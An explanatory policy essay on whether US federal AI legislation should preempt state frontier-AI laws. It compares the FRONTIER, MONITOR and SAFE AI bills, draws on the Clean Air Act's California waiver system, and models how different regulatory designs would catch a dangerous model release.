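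It was unclear how many state laws the draft would displace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, notes that no existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent. Some commentators thought the phrase covered only the three frontier AI laws, but Bullock expected courts to read it more broadly.

### The case for a single national rule

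Supporters of a ceiling say a patchwork of state laws is expensive and confusing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), from the Cato Institute, argues that experience with other digital technologies shows this. The best-known cost estimate comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.

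That was a projection, and it covered businesses of every kind, while frontier AI laws apply to a handful of developers. Only California's law is in force, so nobody could yet have measured the cost of following all three.

The cost of complying with many state laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose one state's law costs a developer $2 million a year to follow. Fifty laws with nothing in common would cost $100 million a year, a fifth of the revenue of a developer that takes in $500 million. If the laws were similar enough that each one after the first added only $100,000, all fifty would cost about $7 million. The present looks closer to the second case, since CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That would change if state laws began to conflict.

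Bullock's argument from expertise is stronger. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its yearly audits, and because developers pay the auditors, auditors may compete by being lenient. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department's AI testing center could have licensed auditors, set minimum standards and revoked licenses. It would also have received $100 million a year, ten times its current funding. xAI can meet California's requirements with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, whereas federal officials could have set a minimum quality for such frameworks.

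National security also favors the federal government. It can test models against classified information and negotiate with foreign governments, and a state can do neither very well.

But expertise and national security are reasons to build a capable federal regulator, and Congress could do that without taking authority away from the states. Only the arguments about cost and clarity require preemption. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much state law.

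### The case for state power

States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling." He called state lawmakers a backstop for holding technology companies accountable.

One part of the draft bill supports this objection. California requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would have partly preempted that law and directed a federal agency to develop voluntary standards instead. The FAQ also defends preempting a California law on disclosing training data, because it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. That scope is a reasonable complaint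 about one law, but it doesn't show that states should lose the power to write better ones.

A federal ceiling is riskier if it takes effect before the federal rules do. If Congress displaced state laws immediately but federal officials took 18 months to write their rules, developers would be subject to neither for half of a three-year preemption. Preemption also removed a useful state safeguard a few years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws on abusive mortgages.

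States also protect against a federal regulator that loses interest. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the new system, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a strong federal floor and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker national standards.

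Existing state laws are fairly weak, though, and none lets officials block a model on their own authority. Preemption would mostly take away states' chance to pass stronger laws later. Bullock suggests a compromise in which Congress displaces a state duty only where it creates a matching federal one. That would avoid duplicate paperwork and an immediate gap in regulation, but if the federal duty proved too weak, states could not strengthen it.

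### The three bills of December 2026

Congress has moved away from limiting how strict state AI laws can be. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan later revised it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main bills now preempts stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

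| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed for each release | Yes |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
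| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act requires developers to get approval, so a model stays off the market if officials ignore the application. Under emergency powers, a model stays on the market if officials ignore a warning. Licensing is therefore safer when the regulator is slow or distracted, but it also delays harmless models more often.

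Trahan's office described the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers in its July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would have fixed much of what critics disliked about the June withdrawal. The July version would also have made this process the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

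A verifier that found such a risk would have had 72 hours to tell the secretary, but the secretary could have done nothing. The bill also depended heavily on a new under secretary, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions section, although the under secretary would have to issue several sets of rules within 180 days.

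The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a national floor with a strong regulator. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Officials would test models before companies used them, even internally, which would cover the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. They could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but warn that most of it would take 18 months to start. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

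### How the Clean Air Act shares power over cars

American car pollution rules have combined a national standard with state power for more than half a century. In 1967 Congress stopped states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, because carmakers feared having to build different cars for different states. It made an exception for California, which had severe smog and had already set standards.

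The system now works in three steps:

1. The EPA sets a national standard.
2. California can set its own if the EPA grants a waiver.
3. Other states with polluted air can keep the national standard or adopt California's, but they can't write a third.

The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California had no reasonable basis for judging its standards at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards give carmakers too little time to develop the technology.

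According to the EPA, new cars emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Federal standards account for much of this reduction, but California often acted first. In 1973 the EPA gave carmakers another year to meet a strict national standard but set a tougher interim limit for California, so that carmakers could introduce catalytic converters there before selling them nationwide. Several years before the federal government did, California also required cars to have onboard computers that detect faults in their pollution controls. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that California's separate standards had been beneficial and should continue.

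The weak point of this arrangement is the waiver, because the federal government can refuse or revoke it. The EPA refused one for greenhouse gas standards in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew a later one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. Each reversal followed a change to a president with a different view of climate policy. In 2025 Congress canceled three waivers using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel recent federal rules. One had allowed California to end most sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not apply to waivers. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

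A similar arrangement for AI would limit the patchwork to two sets of rules. States could be stricter than the national rule but never laxer, which suits a danger too serious to learn about through accidents. Carmakers had to build different cars for California, but an AI developer could often meet a stricter rule on testing or reporting without training a second model.

Congress should probably set a federal minimum standard that states can exceed without a waiver. If states need federal permission to adopt stricter rules, each new administration can revoke it. Without that requirement, opponents of stricter state rules would have to change the law or win in court.

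### One release under each design

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can break into power companies' control systems, but the developer's own tests have not revealed this ability. Each outside reviewer takes 30 days, misses 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe ones. As before, a fifth of these errors have a shared cause. The exclusive regulator reviews the model alone, while each of the other designs has three reviewers.

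Under the national floor, two states review the model alongside the national regulator and can block it within their own borders, a power no state has today. If the national regulator misses the danger, there is about an 80 percent chance that a state will notice it. But even if that state bans the model, someone elsewhere could still use it to attack the state's power grid. The extra reviews prevent this only if the developer responds by withdrawing the model everywhere.

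The lead body reviews the model itself, then takes another 15 days to consider the other two reviewers' objections. It catches 90 percent of dangerous models on its own. If it accepts half of the objections it had not already raised, it catches another 4 percent and misses about 6 percent.

In the last design, any of the three bodies can block the release nationwide. Suppose that one time in ten, the objecting bodies all wait for someone else to act. The backstop then has a week to step in and does so nine times in ten.

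| Design | Decision | Dangerous model released | Safe model stopped | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive regulator | Day 30 | 10% | 10% | The regulator |
| National floor | Day 30, if the states keep up | 2% to 10% | 10% nationwide, 24% in at least one place | National regulator for the minimum, each state for its own decision |
| Lead body | Day 45 | 6% | 17% | Lead body |
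| Independent bodies with a backstop | Day 30, or day 37 if the backstop steps in | 3% | 24% | Any body that saw the danger and waited, then the backstop |

These figures assume equally good reviewers. An exclusive regulator that missed only 3 percent would match the design with a backstop and would probably stop fewer safe models.

The designs also differ in how they handle a danger that everyone misses until an outside researcher finds it a month after the release. An exclusive regulator would have to admit its mistake. Under a floor, the researcher could take the evidence to a state attorney general. Under a lead body, any member could ask to reopen the case, though the lead body might defend its earlier decision. With a backstop, the warning would start a deadline.

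None of these reviews is quick enough for a model that is already attacking computers. Any of the four designs could let one official suspend such a model immediately and require someone else to review the order within days.
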